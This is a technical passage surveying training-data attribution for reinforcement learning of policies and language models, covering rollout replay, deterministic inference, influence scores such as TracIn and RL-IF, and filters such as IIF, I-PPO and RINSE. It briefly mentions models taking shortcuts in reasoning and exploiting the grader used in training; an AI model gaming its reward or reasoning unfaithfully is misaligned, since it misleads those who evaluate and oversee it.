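*GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recorded trajectories. These trajectories are fixed before training, like any other dataset. If a reinforcement-learning run saved its rollouts, they can also be used as a fixed dataset. Feeding them back into the trainer in the original order repeats the updates without generating new ones.

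| Input | Replaying stored rollouts | Generating them again |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and optimizer state | Saved | Saved |
| Tokens, advantages, sampling log-probabilities | Saved | Recomputed |
| Which rollouts formed each minibatch | Saved | Saved, or recomputed from seeds if nothing depended on timing |
| Trainer | Must be repeatable | Must be repeatable |
| Sampler | Not needed | Must be repeatable |
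| Grader | Not needed | Same version, repeatable |
| Environment, for agents | Not needed | Must give the same replies |

If MAGIC uses stored advantages, it holds the advantages of the rest of the group fixed when one example's weight changes, as AdamW-influence does. If the log also has every reward and the group memberships, MAGIC could apply the example weights when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, and so account for how reweighting one example changes the other advantages.

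The sampling log-probabilities involve a similar choice. The denominator of PPO's ratio comes from an earlier version of the policy, which earlier rollouts helped to shape. Removing an early rollout changes only the numerator if the replay treats the denominator as a fixed number from the log, but changes both if the replay recomputes the denominator from the weights. Both methods can reproduce the original updates, but they give different derivatives, so anyone reporting attribution scores should state which method they used.

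### Generating the rollouts again

Storing rollouts is usually better than regenerating them, because they take up little space and regeneration is slow. Repeatable generation is useful when a run saved only its seeds, or when someone wants to test a score by removing a rollout and regenerating everything after it. In that test, it keeps random differences between the two runs from being mixed in with the effect of the removal. Even with repeatable generation, MAGIC can't follow a rollout's effect on later data, which RL-IF tries to do. Tokens are discrete, so a tiny change in the weights leaves almost every sampled token the same, and the gradient through the sampling step is zero.

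Fixing the seed is not enough to repeat the sampling. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) explains that verl, an open-source training library, can produce different reward curves from identical settings, for reasons that include GPU arithmetic, request scheduling and the makeup of each batch. The batch matters because the software chooses its calculation routines by batch size, and different routines round differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a 30-billion-weight model that always picked the most likely token. Changing only the server's load altered the text of 790 out of 1,319 answers to maths problems and changed the final result in 33.

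The remedy is to make each response independent of the rest of its batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab did this in September 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cut the overhead to about 34% and showed that two reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves.

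Detent reduces the slowdown further by keeping the fast routines and fixing only the choice between them. Xin and colleagues generated 512 seeded rollouts with each of three models, the largest with 70 billion weights. All were bit-for-bit identical when regenerated in different batches, and throughput was 8 to 16% lower than with standard settings. When the trainer ran on the same routines, it matched the sampler's log-probability for every token over 100 steps of training an 8-billion-weight model, compared with 1% to 48% of tokens in the standard setup. The time per token for a whole training step stayed within 4% of the standard setup's, though in another experiment with a 1.5-billion-weight model it was 18% longer.

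Large developers have also started building this in. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic routines that give identical results across pretraining, later training and inference, with little slowdown. Slowdown is therefore no longer a strong argument against repeatable generation, at least for models that just write an answer.

However, Detent guarantees matching outputs only with the same model, engine, type of GPU and settings, so the log has to record all of these and someone has to be able to recreate them later. Splitting the model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order of the additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this with routines that always add in the same order.

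Recomputing a run is harder for agents, because the environment also has to return the same results. In the system LMSYS (2026) describes, each rollout has its own isolated environment, which carries out the model's actions and produces the reward. A command that reads the clock, downloads a file or times out may return something different on the second run, and every later token can then change. Saving the environment's outputs and reusing them would avoid this until the model takes an action it didn't take in the first run. Xin and colleagues leave agent training to future work.

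vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates bit-for-bit agreement between sampler and trainer, but it alternates between the two on a single machine, a setup it describes as uncommon in large runs. In asynchronous training, the sampler and trainer run at the same time. Regenerating a rollout then also requires the policy version that produced each token, and it is simpler to save the tokens.

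## Attribution within one round of PPO

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of changing data by attributing within a single round of PPO. The buffer of experience stays fixed during the round's updates, so TracIn applies to them much as it would to a short supervised run. The scores leave out any effect on the data of later rounds, which RL-IF is meant to capture.

### Records, targets and scores

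Most of the experiments use a small network that acts in a simulated environment, one step at a time. Each step produces a record:

$$z=(s,\ a,\ r,\ \log\pi,\ v,\ \hat A).$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent observed, $a$ the action it took, $r$ the reward and $\log\pi$ the sampling log-probability of the action. The value estimate $v$ comes from PPO's second network, which predicts future reward from that state, and $\hat A$ is the advantage. In the standard setup, a round collects 2,048 records and passes over them 10 times in minibatches of 64, which gives 320 updates.

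There are two target functions. The first is for questions about a particular action, such as why a simulated car slows down behind another:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The second is for questions about how well the agent does overall. Expected return (the total reward of an episode) would be the natural choice, but measuring it takes fresh data from each new policy, and the results are noisy. Hu and colleagues use a stand-in:

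$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big].$$

The stand-in for expected return is an average that rises when the policy makes better-than-expected actions more likely. The reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the one from the start of the round, so the buffer contains the samples and advantages needed to compute this average. Liu and colleagues, who introduced RL-IF, prove that the stand-in and the true expected return have the same gradient at the reference policy, up to a constant, if the advantages are exact. In practice the advantages are estimates, and their errors enter both the records and the target.

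The score of record $i$ is the TracIn sum over the updates that used it, without the learning rate:

$$I_i=\sum_{j:\,z_i\in B_j}\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j,z_i).$$

Training maximises the PPO objective $L$, so a positive score means the record increased the target. When the target is the return, a record with a negative score counts as harmful.

### Saving every set of weights, or only the first

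The full sum uses the weights from before each of the 320 updates, which are easy to store for a network with two layers of 64 units. In the paper's language-model experiment, however, a round consists of four passes over 256 responses in minibatches of one, or 1,024 updates. Storing 2.7 billion weights for each update at two bytes per weight would take about 5.5 terabytes per round.

The cheaper version computes each gradient once, at the start of the round. Every probability ratio is 1 at that point and nothing is clipped, so the policy gradient from a record is its advantage times $g_i=\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$. For the return target, the score becomes

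$$I_i=\hat A_i\,g_i\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\hat A_j\,g_j.$$

The second factor is the average policy gradient of the whole buffer, so a record's score measures how much the record agrees with the round's data as a whole, including itself.

| Input | All updates | Start of the round only |
|---|---|---|
| State, action and advantage | Needed | Needed |
| Sampling log-probability | Needed for the ratio and clipping | Not needed |
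| Minibatch membership | Needed | Not needed if the run used every record equally often |
| Weights | Before every update | At the start |
| Reward and value estimate | To rebuild or check the advantage | To rebuild or check the advantage |

If a few records are missing from the log, the effect on the remaining records' scores depends on the target. An action's log-probability doesn't depend on the buffer, so the scores stay correct as long as the weights are saved. The return target is an average over the buffer, so every score shifts. The shift could be large if a filter rejected the missing records, since those are unlikely to resemble the rest.

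### Why the advantages have to be in the log

A record's advantage depends on more than that record. PPO usually works backwards through an episode:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}-v_t,\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}.$$

The term $\delta_t$ is how much better the step turned out than the value network predicted. At Hu and colleagues' settings ($\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=0.95$), the weight on later steps halves about every 11 steps. Rebuilding one advantage therefore requires the rewards and value estimates of the steps after it, and the points where episodes ended. If the buffer stopped mid-episode, rebuilding the advantage also requires the value estimate for the state after the buffer's last step.

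A log needs more than a list of the records that survived a filter. *Not All Transitions Matter* (Basnet, 2026) computes and normalises advantages over the whole buffer before dropping a random share of the records, so recomputing the advantages from the remaining records would give different values. Some trainers normalise within each minibatch instead, so their logs need either the normalised values or a list of which records were in each minibatch.

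Recomputing the value estimates with a later network is also unsafe, because the value network trains during the round too. Suppose the last action of an episode earned a reward of 0.8 when the network predicted 0.5, so the advantage was +0.3. If the network predicts 0.9 for that state by the end of the round, the recomputed advantage is −0.1. This reverses the record's gradient and gives its score for any action the wrong sign. Saving the original advantages for all 2,048 records avoids this error and takes 8 kilobytes.

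### What the lowest-scoring records had in common

The lowest-scoring records for return tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, these records included moves away from the goal with positive advantages and moves towards it with negative ones. Hu and colleagues checked this by estimating the true advantages from the average return of many simulated trajectories from the same state and action. Many of the lowest-scoring records had advantages of the opposite sign to these estimates, and the errors were large.

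This makes sense given the formula. If most advantages in the buffer are roughly right, the average gradient points in a useful direction, and the gradient of a record whose advantage has the wrong sign usually points against it. The method depends on most advantages being roughly right. In one round of the driving environment, Highway, standard PPO was making the policy worse, and removing the low-scoring records didn't help.

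For the action target, slowing down behind another car, Hu and colleagues found that the highest-scoring records changed over training. Early on, these were records where the agent slowed down with a positive advantage or did something else with a negative one, in almost any traffic situation. Later they came mostly from situations similar to the target. Near convergence, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was mainly noise, so a log of only the final rounds would be a poor place to look for the origin of the behaviour.

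### Filtering the buffer

In a first test on single rounds, Hu and colleagues removed every record with a negative return score and repeated the updates from the same starting weights. The resulting policy was usually better than the one trained on the full buffer, while removing a similar number of random records usually produced a worse one.

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) does this throughout training. In each round, it collects the buffer, scores every record at the round's starting weights, drops a share of those with negative scores and trains on the rest. It then uses the improved policy to collect data for the next round. Across six environments, IIF needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. The share dropped ranged from half of the negative records in FrozenLake to a sixteenth in BipedalWalker, a walking robot. Hu and colleagues tried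 several shares and reported the best for each environment, so a first attempt in a new environment would probably gain less.

They also used IIF to make GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, less toxic. The model continued short prompts by 30 tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. A record was now a whole prompt and response, and the target used the response's total log-probability and the advantage at its last token. (The original return target sped up learning at first but ended no better than standard PPO.)

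Filtering removed about half of the responses in each round. Scoring took about 2 seconds, and a round took 45 seconds instead of 88. Training also reached a higher reward and converged in about half as many rounds, so the whole job took about a quarter of the runtime.

### I-PPO: filtering reasoning by comparison with human solutions

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, apply the idea to language models that learn to reason. Their method, I-PPO, differs from IIF mainly in its target. Instead of comparing each rollout with the rest of the buffer, it compares it with a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer:

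1. The model writes 8 responses to each of 64 questions, which fills a buffer of 512 rollouts. Each is stored with its reward, value estimates and advantages.
2. I-PPO computes the gradient of the ordinary supervised loss on the validation solutions at the current weights.
3. It takes the dot product of that gradient with the gradient of each rollout's PPO loss.
4. It drops rollouts with negative scores and weights the others by their score divided by the average score of those kept.
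5. It trains on the result for two passes.

If two rollouts remain, with scores of 3 and 1, the average is 2 and the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. These weights multiply the rollouts' contributions to the policy update, so a log of an I-PPO run has to include the weights and the list of dropped rollouts. Otherwise, a later attribution would credit dropped rollouts and get the size of the other rollouts' contributions wrong.

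The tests covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. I-PPO gave a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on the GSM8K maths problems, 68.3% of responses were correct with I-PPO, compared with 55.7% with PPO. Scoring took 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute per buffer, but later steps became faster as more rollouts received negative scores. Dropping half the rollouts at random performed worse than I-PPO.

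The significance figures use standard errors from five evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. I-PPO also had information that plain PPO lacked, because it had access to the validation solutions during its updates. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the validation set makes the scores less accurate.

They also had GPT-4o label the reasoning in responses whose final answers were correct. For the Qwen model's maths responses, 26% of those with negative scores took shortcuts, compared with 13% of those with positive scores. They take this as evidence that the scores detect unfaithful reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the validation solutions spell out their steps, so a gradient that makes those solutions more likely also makes that style more likely. Under either explanation, the scores would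 be useful for choosing what to train on.

Other systems use similar comparisons to select prompts instead of rollouts. *GradAlign* (2026) ranks problems by how well their policy gradients agree with those from a validation set, much as CROPI does.

### Why a useful filter may not identify causes

Hu and colleagues name two limits of their own scores. The first is that TracIn's formula is for SGD, while much of reinforcement learning uses Adam. They used SGD to train agents in most of the small environments, so this limit affects only the results for BipedalWalker and the language model, which used Adam. Those scores leave out the optimizer's scaling and momentum. The second, more serious limit is that a score has no clear counterfactual meaning. It doesn't estimate what would have happened without the record, partly because TracIn isn't designed to estimate that, but mainly because removing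 the record would also have changed later data.

Liu and colleagues removed subsets of records from two consecutive rounds, retrained with new rollouts, and compared the results with the TracIn scores. The correlations were 0.06 for Ant and 0.14 for HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots. Yet in the same environments, IIF reached its performance targets with 86% and 58%, respectively, of the data that standard PPO needed. The removal test is somewhat demanding for a method that aims to explain a single round, but the results show that a filter can help even when its scores hardly predict the effects of removal.

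A filter changes more than which records are used, since a smaller buffer also means fewer updates per pass and different noise. Basnet found that dropping a random 25% of records matched standard PPO in five environments, including LunarLander. Hu and colleagues, who also used LunarLander, report that random filtering did worse than no filtering. Both studies are small, and Basnet changed the network size along with the drop rate in two environments, so it is hard to say how harmless random deletion is. Any claim for a filter still needs a comparison with random deletion. Hu and colleagues made that comparison, and it supports the claim that their scores contain useful information.

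That information may be quite general, though. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, drop stretches of experience whose gradient disagrees with the average of their minibatch, without defining any target. On two navigation tasks, agents trained with this filter learned faster than agents trained with IIF, and on the harder task they also finished clearly ahead. The two methods are more similar than they look, because at the start of a round IIF's return score also measures agreement with an average gradient. Neither method has to identify which records produced a particular behaviour. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, reports a similar problem in GRPO, where ranking steps by gradient size alone often did as well as the best targeted method.

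Scoring records by their agreement with the average gradient can also mislead when one record dominates the average. Take four records whose gradients along a single weight are 1, 1, 1 and −5. Their average is −0.5, so the first three score −0.5 each and the fourth scores 2.5. A filter would drop the three that agree with each other and keep the outlier. Jia and colleagues call this self-protection, and they offer a version that compares each record with the average of the others. The problem should be smaller in a buffer of 2,048 records than in a minibatch or a group of eight.

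Removing records in bulk also provides little evidence about individual records. In LunarLander, dropping all the records with negative scores cut the rounds needed by 9% on average, while dropping only the lowest eighth cut them by 28%. If each negative score measured the harm done by that record, and the harms added up, dropping all the negative records would always be best. Hu and colleagues suggest that the influences don't add up. A record may look harmful on its own and still be useful once others are removed.

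Because the buffer is fixed within a round, one can test a record's effect directly by restoring the weights and optimizer state from the start of the round, leaving that record out of the saved minibatches, repeating the updates and measuring the change in the target. In FrozenLake, the updates for a round take about 2 seconds, so testing all 2,048 records would take a little over an hour. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, testing all 256 responses in a round would take about six hours on Hu and colleagues' hardware.

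## RL-IF: following a rollout's effect into later rounds

Single-round scores leave out a record's effects on later rounds. RL-IF, which Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tracks them. Like SGD-influence, it starts at the update from which the record is removed and carries the resulting small difference in the weights forward. A second term accounts for the different data that a policy with different weights generates. The experiments give fairly good evidence that looking several rounds ahead improves the scores, but much weaker evidence about the second term. If the run also chooses its prompts adaptively, removing the record has a further effect that neither term covers.

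### One use removed, and new rollouts afterwards

Suppose minibatch $l$ of round $k$ contains a record $z$. Take $z$ out of that minibatch only, continue training from there, and let the altered policy collect its own data in every later round. If training really ended at weights $\theta_T$ and the altered run ends at $\tilde\theta_T$, the leave-one-out effect is

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z)=f(\tilde\theta_T)-f(\theta_T).$$

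On the walking robot Ant, each record enters 20 minibatches within its round, so the effect of dropping it entirely is roughly the sum of its effects in those 20 minibatches.

Under this definition, two reruns of the altered policy would collect different data and end with different parameters, so the effect is a property of the record only if we average over many reruns. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) builds this average into its definition of the effect. It keeps everything up to and including the record fixed, changes the weight on the record's update, and defines the effect as the change in the expected outcome over all the data that could follow.

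Other papers measure different effects. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper that preceded RL-IF, holds all later rollouts fixed. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, score a whole training example instead of one use of a rollout. These choices matter even without approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the exact effects of removing an example and of giving it extra weight on a simple image classifier, and the two effects produced different rankings.

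Holding later data fixed can even give the wrong sign. In Rege's example, a learner chooses between two arms and divides each reward by the probability of the arm it chose, so a reward from an unlikely arm moves it further. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward, arm 2 gives one 95% of the time, the learner is at 50:50 after one round, and the learning rate for the second round is 1.5. By Rege's formulas, raising arm 1's probability by 0.01 at that point lowers its expected final probability by 0.0006 if the second round's data stays fixed, because a reward from arm 1 now moves the learner less. If the learner collects new data, the expected final probability rises by 0.008, because the learner chooses arm 1 more often.

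### The recursion

Let $\theta_{t,j}$ be the weights after update $j$ of round $t$, and $\theta_{t,0}$ the weights that generated the round's data. Each update averages the gradients of a minibatch $D_{t,j}$ of $b$ records. Removing $z$ undoes its push, so right after the update the weights differ by

$$\delta_{k,l}=\frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_{k,l-1},z).$$

For the rest of round $k$ the data is already in the buffer, and the difference evolves as it does in SGD-influence. From the next round on, it follows

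$$\delta_{t,j}=O_{t,j}\,\delta_{t,j-1}+S_{t,j}\,\delta_{t,0}.$$

The first term is the optimization effect, which arises because the same minibatch has a different gradient at different weights. It is $O_{t,j}=I-\eta_tH_{t,j}$, where $H_{t,j}$ is the minibatch's average Hessian.

The second term is the sampling effect. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the policy generates record $x$, and $g(x)$ the gradient of the loss on it. The expected gradient is $\sum_xP(x)g(x)$. A change in the sampling policy changes $P$, and since $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, the slope of the expected gradient is the average of $g(x)\nabla\log P(x)^\top$. The minibatch supplies an estimate of that average:

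$$S_{t,j}=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x\in D_{t,j}}\nabla\ell(\theta_{t,j-1},x)\,\nabla\log P(x)^\top.$$

So if the altered weights make a record 2% more likely, its gradient counts for 2% more.

In practice, Liu and colleagues replace $\log P(x)$ with $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the log-probability of the action in its state. This leaves out the policy's effect on which states the agent reaches. The omission matters for a robot, because each step depends on the earlier ones. It should matter less for a language model that answers one prompt at a time, provided each record is a whole response. The prompt is then the starting state, and the token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the response.

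As in SGD-influence, the score is the dot product of the final difference with $\nabla f(\theta_T)$, and one backward pass scores all the records.

### What each term needs

| Part of the calculation | Records it uses |
|---|---|
| Push from the removed use | The record with its advantage and sampling log-probability, the learning rate, and the weights before that update |
| Optimization effect | Every later minibatch, and the weights before each later update |
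| Sampling effect | The same, plus the weights that generated each round's data |
| Target | The final weights, and new rollouts from the final policy with their advantages |

Computing the sampling effect requires the gradients of the sampling log-probabilities, not just their saved values, and computing those gradients requires the weights that generated the data. In ordinary PPO, these are the weights at the end of the previous round, so a log that is sufficient for computing the optimization effect is also sufficient for the sampling effect. In asynchronous training, the log also needs to record which policy version generated each rollout.

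*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* notes that standard on-policy training of language models typically discards rollouts after their round of updates. Unlike single-round attribution, RL-IF needs a later round's data to score every record from the rounds before it.

Saved weights take less space when training changes only a few of them. The paper's language-model experiment uses LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The experiment makes 32 updates per round, so a window of two rounds needs 64 copies of that set.

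The derivation assumes plain SGD, but the Ant, HalfCheetah and language-model runs all used Adam. The scores for these runs therefore leave out the correction that AdamW-influence makes. Computing that correction would also require the optimizer state.

### How well the scores predict removals

The main test is the two-round removal test in which TracIn had low correlations on the two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records. For each subset, they retrained 32 times without it and averaged the change in the target. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the summed scores and the measured changes, with standard errors over three seeds.

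| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

RL-IF is clearly better than chance. Its lead over TracIn is less certain, at about 1.3 standard errors on Ant and 1.7 on HalfCheetah if the errors are independent.

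A correlation of 0.2 is low. If the scores and the effects are roughly normally distributed, RL-IF would put two random subsets in the right order about 56 or 57 times out of 100. As with CROPI's scores, that can be enough for selecting data in bulk, but it comes nowhere near supporting a claim that a particular rollout caused a particular behaviour. (And these are correlations for large subsets. Liu and colleagues tested subsets because the effect of one record usually disappears in the randomness of retraining.)

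Noise in the measurements probably explains some of the shortfall, since it would lower the correlation even if the scores were perfect. Estimating how much would require repeating the retraining and checking how well two independent sets of measured effects agree. The subsets may also have been too large for a first-order method. At the paper's usual settings, a round on either robot has 4,096 records, so each removal would have taken out half the data from the two rounds.

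RL-IF's results look much better when the later rollouts stay fixed. Its scores for single records then correlated highly with retraining, and the correlation declined only slowly as the horizon (the number of rounds over which the effect can spread) grew from one to five. TracIn did well at a horizon of one round but failed at longer ones. So the recursion seems to follow the optimization effect well. But we can't attribute the whole drop in the main test to resampling, because that test also removed far more data.

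### Records that look harmful at first

The horizon can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. In LunarLander, where an agent lands a small spacecraft, Liu and colleagues removed single records and measured how the target changed after different numbers of rounds. They show two records that looked harmful at short horizons but were beneficial at longer ones. According to them, a record that helps stabilise the lander can look bad at first but improve later behaviour.

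Short horizons also systematically overestimated the long-term value of records from late in an episode. A single-round filter would therefore tend to keep too many of these and drop earlier records that would have helped in later rounds. Two records are only an illustration, but this bias gives some reason to distrust the sign of a single-round score, especially when the question is about the finished model.

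### RINSE: going back and training again without the worst records

RINSE uses the scores to filter training data. It works in windows of at most five rounds:

1. Train normally from the current policy and save everything. Stop early if the average return falls.
2. Score every record in the window with the optimization effect only, using the policy at the end of the window as the reference for the target.
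3. Discard the records with the most negative effect on return, typically a tenth.
4. Go back to the policy from the start of the window and train again on the remaining saved records.
5. Start the next window from the resulting policy.

Across six environments, RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than standard PPO to reach the same performance. It also needed fewer than IIF, Hu and colleagues' single-round filter, in all six. The time savings were smaller because scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer. On Ant and FrozenLake, RINSE took slightly longer than standard PPO to reach the same performance.

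Longer windows helped up to about four or five rounds, after which the benefit levelled off or slightly reversed. On HalfCheetah, discarding half or all of the records with negative scores gave a worse final policy than discarding none.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the toxicity experiment with GPT-Neo, using windows of two rounds. RINSE reached standard training's best result more than three times as fast as standard training did, and more than twice as fast as IIF. A separate classifier measured toxicity on prompts from a different dataset, so the improvement doesn't come only from exploiting the grader used in training.

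These are good results for a filter, but they don't show whether the sampling effect is small. RINSE retrains on saved rollouts, so the policy doesn't generate different data within a window. Leaving the sampling effect out of the scores is therefore right for RINSE, even if the effect would be large in a run that resampled the rollouts.

### Is the sampling effect really small?

Liu and colleagues argue that the optimization effect alone is usually a good approximation. Their main experimental support is the near-identical correlations on Ant and HalfCheetah. With two rounds, though, the sampling effect can act only once, on the second round's data, and scores that correlate at 0.2 with the truth are poorly suited to detecting a missing term.

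A direct test on FrozenLake gave the opposite result. RL-IF's estimates had a correlation of 0.687 with measured leave-one-out effects when it used both terms, and 0.461 when it used the optimization effect alone. TracIn's correlation was 0.538. The difference between the two versions of RL-IF is about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be chance.

The paper also proves a bound on the gap between the two versions. The bound assumes that the learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds since the removal. It also assumes that the learning rate times the largest curvature, summed over the updates in the first round after the removal, is below 1. On Ant, the learning rate is 0.0001 and the measured curvature is about 2,400, which gives 0.24 per update. The condition therefore allows at most four updates, but Ant's 20 passes over the data require at least 20. The bound therefore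 doesn't show that the sampling effect on Ant is small, though it may be.

Liu and colleagues compute a ratio to explain why FrozenLake differs. The ratio rises with the learning rate and the size of the log-probability gradients, falls with curvature, and is about four orders of magnitude larger on FrozenLake than on Ant. This fits the results, but the bound uses a different quantity and gets looser as curvature grows.

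Rege's analysis also gives some support. In the two-armed example, the gap between fixed and new data shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so the sign reversal disappears when steps are small. But the proof requires probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, and the bound grows with the inverse cube of the smallest probability. Language models give many tokens a probability close to 0 or 1, so the result is hard to apply to them.

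The sampling term itself may also have a problem, though this is an inference from the formulas that no experiment has checked. If removing a record makes an action 10% more likely in the next round, the denominator of PPO's probability ratio also rises by 10%, and on average the two changes cancel. RL-IF's derivation includes the first change but treats the denominator as fixed.

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. The better action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the agent chooses the better one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})=0.2$. The expected policy gradient is $p(1-p)$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(1-2p)=0.096$. The optimization term alone equals this slope. With advantages of 0.8 and −0.2, the sampling term adds another 0.096, so the total is twice the correct slope.

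If this is right, the remaining sampling effect under PPO without clipping comes mainly from changes in the advantages and in which states the agent visits. The practical version of RL-IF leaves out both changes. Comparing RL-IF's two versions would then show that one particular term is small on the robots, which is a weaker finding than showing that new data hardly matters. Liu and colleagues say the sampling term need not always be the smaller one, and they leave open when it would dominate.

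### A difficulty filter adds an effect that no term covers

None of the RL-IF experiments chose its training prompts adaptively, and the language-model runs drew theirs from a list shuffled in advance. What follows is therefore inference from the formula. The probability of a training record in a language-model run has two factors, one for drawing the prompt and one for the response:

$$\log P(\text{prompt},\text{response})=\log q(\text{prompt})+\log\pi_\theta(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

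If prompts come from a fixed list in random order, $q$ doesn't depend on the model, and RL-IF needs only the second part. With difficulty filtering, $q$ does depend on the model. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes methods that try out candidate prompts with the current model from methods that predict difficulty from past results, and the two cause different problems.

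*DAPO*'s filter tests each candidate prompt on the current policy, so the prompt's chance of passing depends only on that policy. RL-IF's general derivation accounts for this dependence, but its practical formula doesn't, because it treats each response separately. One could instead treat the whole group as a single record and subtract the average log-probability gradient of the groups the filter kept. Both calculations need only those kept groups.

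*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) describes a sampler that keeps a Beta distribution for each prompt to represent uncertainty about its success rate, and updates it after each success or failure. The sampler uses these distributions to choose informative prompts without generating trial answers. The data in round $t$ therefore depends on both the current policy and the sampler's state $c_t$, which reflects results from many earlier policies.

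Removing a rollout could change which prompt the sampler draws next. Suppose the sampler starts each prompt with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and draws the prompt whose estimated success rate is closest to 50%. Prompt A has 4 successes in 8 attempts, so its estimate is 5/10, or 50%. Prompt B's estimate is 46%, so the sampler draws A. Removing one of A's successes lowers its estimate to 4/9, or 44%, and the sampler draws B instead. The next group of rollouts is then for a different problem, even if the weights haven't changed.

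Whether the counterfactual includes that deletion depends on how the counterfactual is defined. RL-LOO removes a rollout from an update, but the sampler could still count the rollout's result. Rege's definition explicitly keeps the record in the history and suppresses only its effect on the weights. Even then, the altered policy gets different results in later rounds, which change the sampler's state and the prompts it draws. The rollout therefore affects later rounds through the sampler under either definition, but this effect starts immediately only if the counterfactual includes the deletion.

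If $\chi_t$ is the change in the sampler's state, the recursion needs a third term:

$$\delta_{t,j}=O_{t,j}\,\delta_{t,j-1}+S_{t,j}\,\delta_{t,0}+Q_{t,j}\,\chi_t,\qquad Q_{t,j}=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x\in D_{t,j}}\nabla\ell(\theta_{t,j-1},x)\,\nabla_c\log q(\text{prompt}_x\mid c_t)^\top.$$

A second recursion would have to carry $\chi_t$ forward through every later success and failure. The formula also requires a sampler that draws prompts at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with its state. If the sampler always takes the closest prompt, as in the example, a small change in its state usually has no effect and occasionally swaps one prompt for another, which a gradient can't capture.

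Nobody has measured how large this term is. One rollout changes the count for only one prompt, which suggests a small effect. But an update that teaches the model a general technique could change its success rate on hundreds of prompts, and the sampler would respond to all of them.

Estimating the term would require the sampler's state in each round, the rule that turns the state into probabilities, and the result of every rollout that updated the state, including rollouts that were never used to update the model. The state would take less than 400 kilobytes per round to store, assuming two four-byte numbers per prompt and 47,000 prompts, the size of CROPI's largest problem set.

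In a related result, Rege proves that the effect of a removal can in principle be worked out from the data that unaltered training produces, if the choice of prompts depends only on recorded history and the learner affects later data only through its own actions. One run is only a single draw of that data, so an estimate could still be very noisy. If prompt choice depends on the learner's state in some unknown way, the effect can't be worked out, because two samplers could produce identical logs and still react differently to the removal. A sampler that reads only past successes and failures meets Rege's condition on prompt choice as long as the log contains all of them. If the log leaves out the results of discarded rollouts, it is missing part of the history that determined the prompts.

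## What pipelines with difficulty filtering write down

We need to know what a model's filter discarded to tell which rollouts trained the model. The training software holds this information in memory during the run, but by default it doesn't save most of it to disk. Filters also run at different points in the pipeline, so a log that is complete for one filter may be nearly useless for another.

### How the training data depart from the prompt list

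The best-known filter is the dynamic sampling in *DAPO*, which drops groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and fills a buffer with the rest. Adding it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change in the paper.

To know what trained the model, we need a list of the groups in the buffer when the updates began. Step numbers can be misleading. In *DAPO*'s pseudocode, a step that leaves the buffer short ends without an update, so the counter includes rounds of sampling that involved no training. The last draw may also overfill the buffer, and the pseudocode doesn't specify what happens to the surplus. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes another version of the loop, which accumulates groups with varied rewards across batches until it reaches the target size.

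*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter filter that keeps a prompt only if its pass rate falls between two limits, such as 25% and 75%. The system generates many groups at once, starting with the prompts it has visited least. As each group finishes, the system checks its pass rate and either adds it to the batch or drops it, until the batch has 16 prompts. The selection therefore depends partly on which groups finish first, which probably favours short responses. The log has to list the groups in each finished batch.

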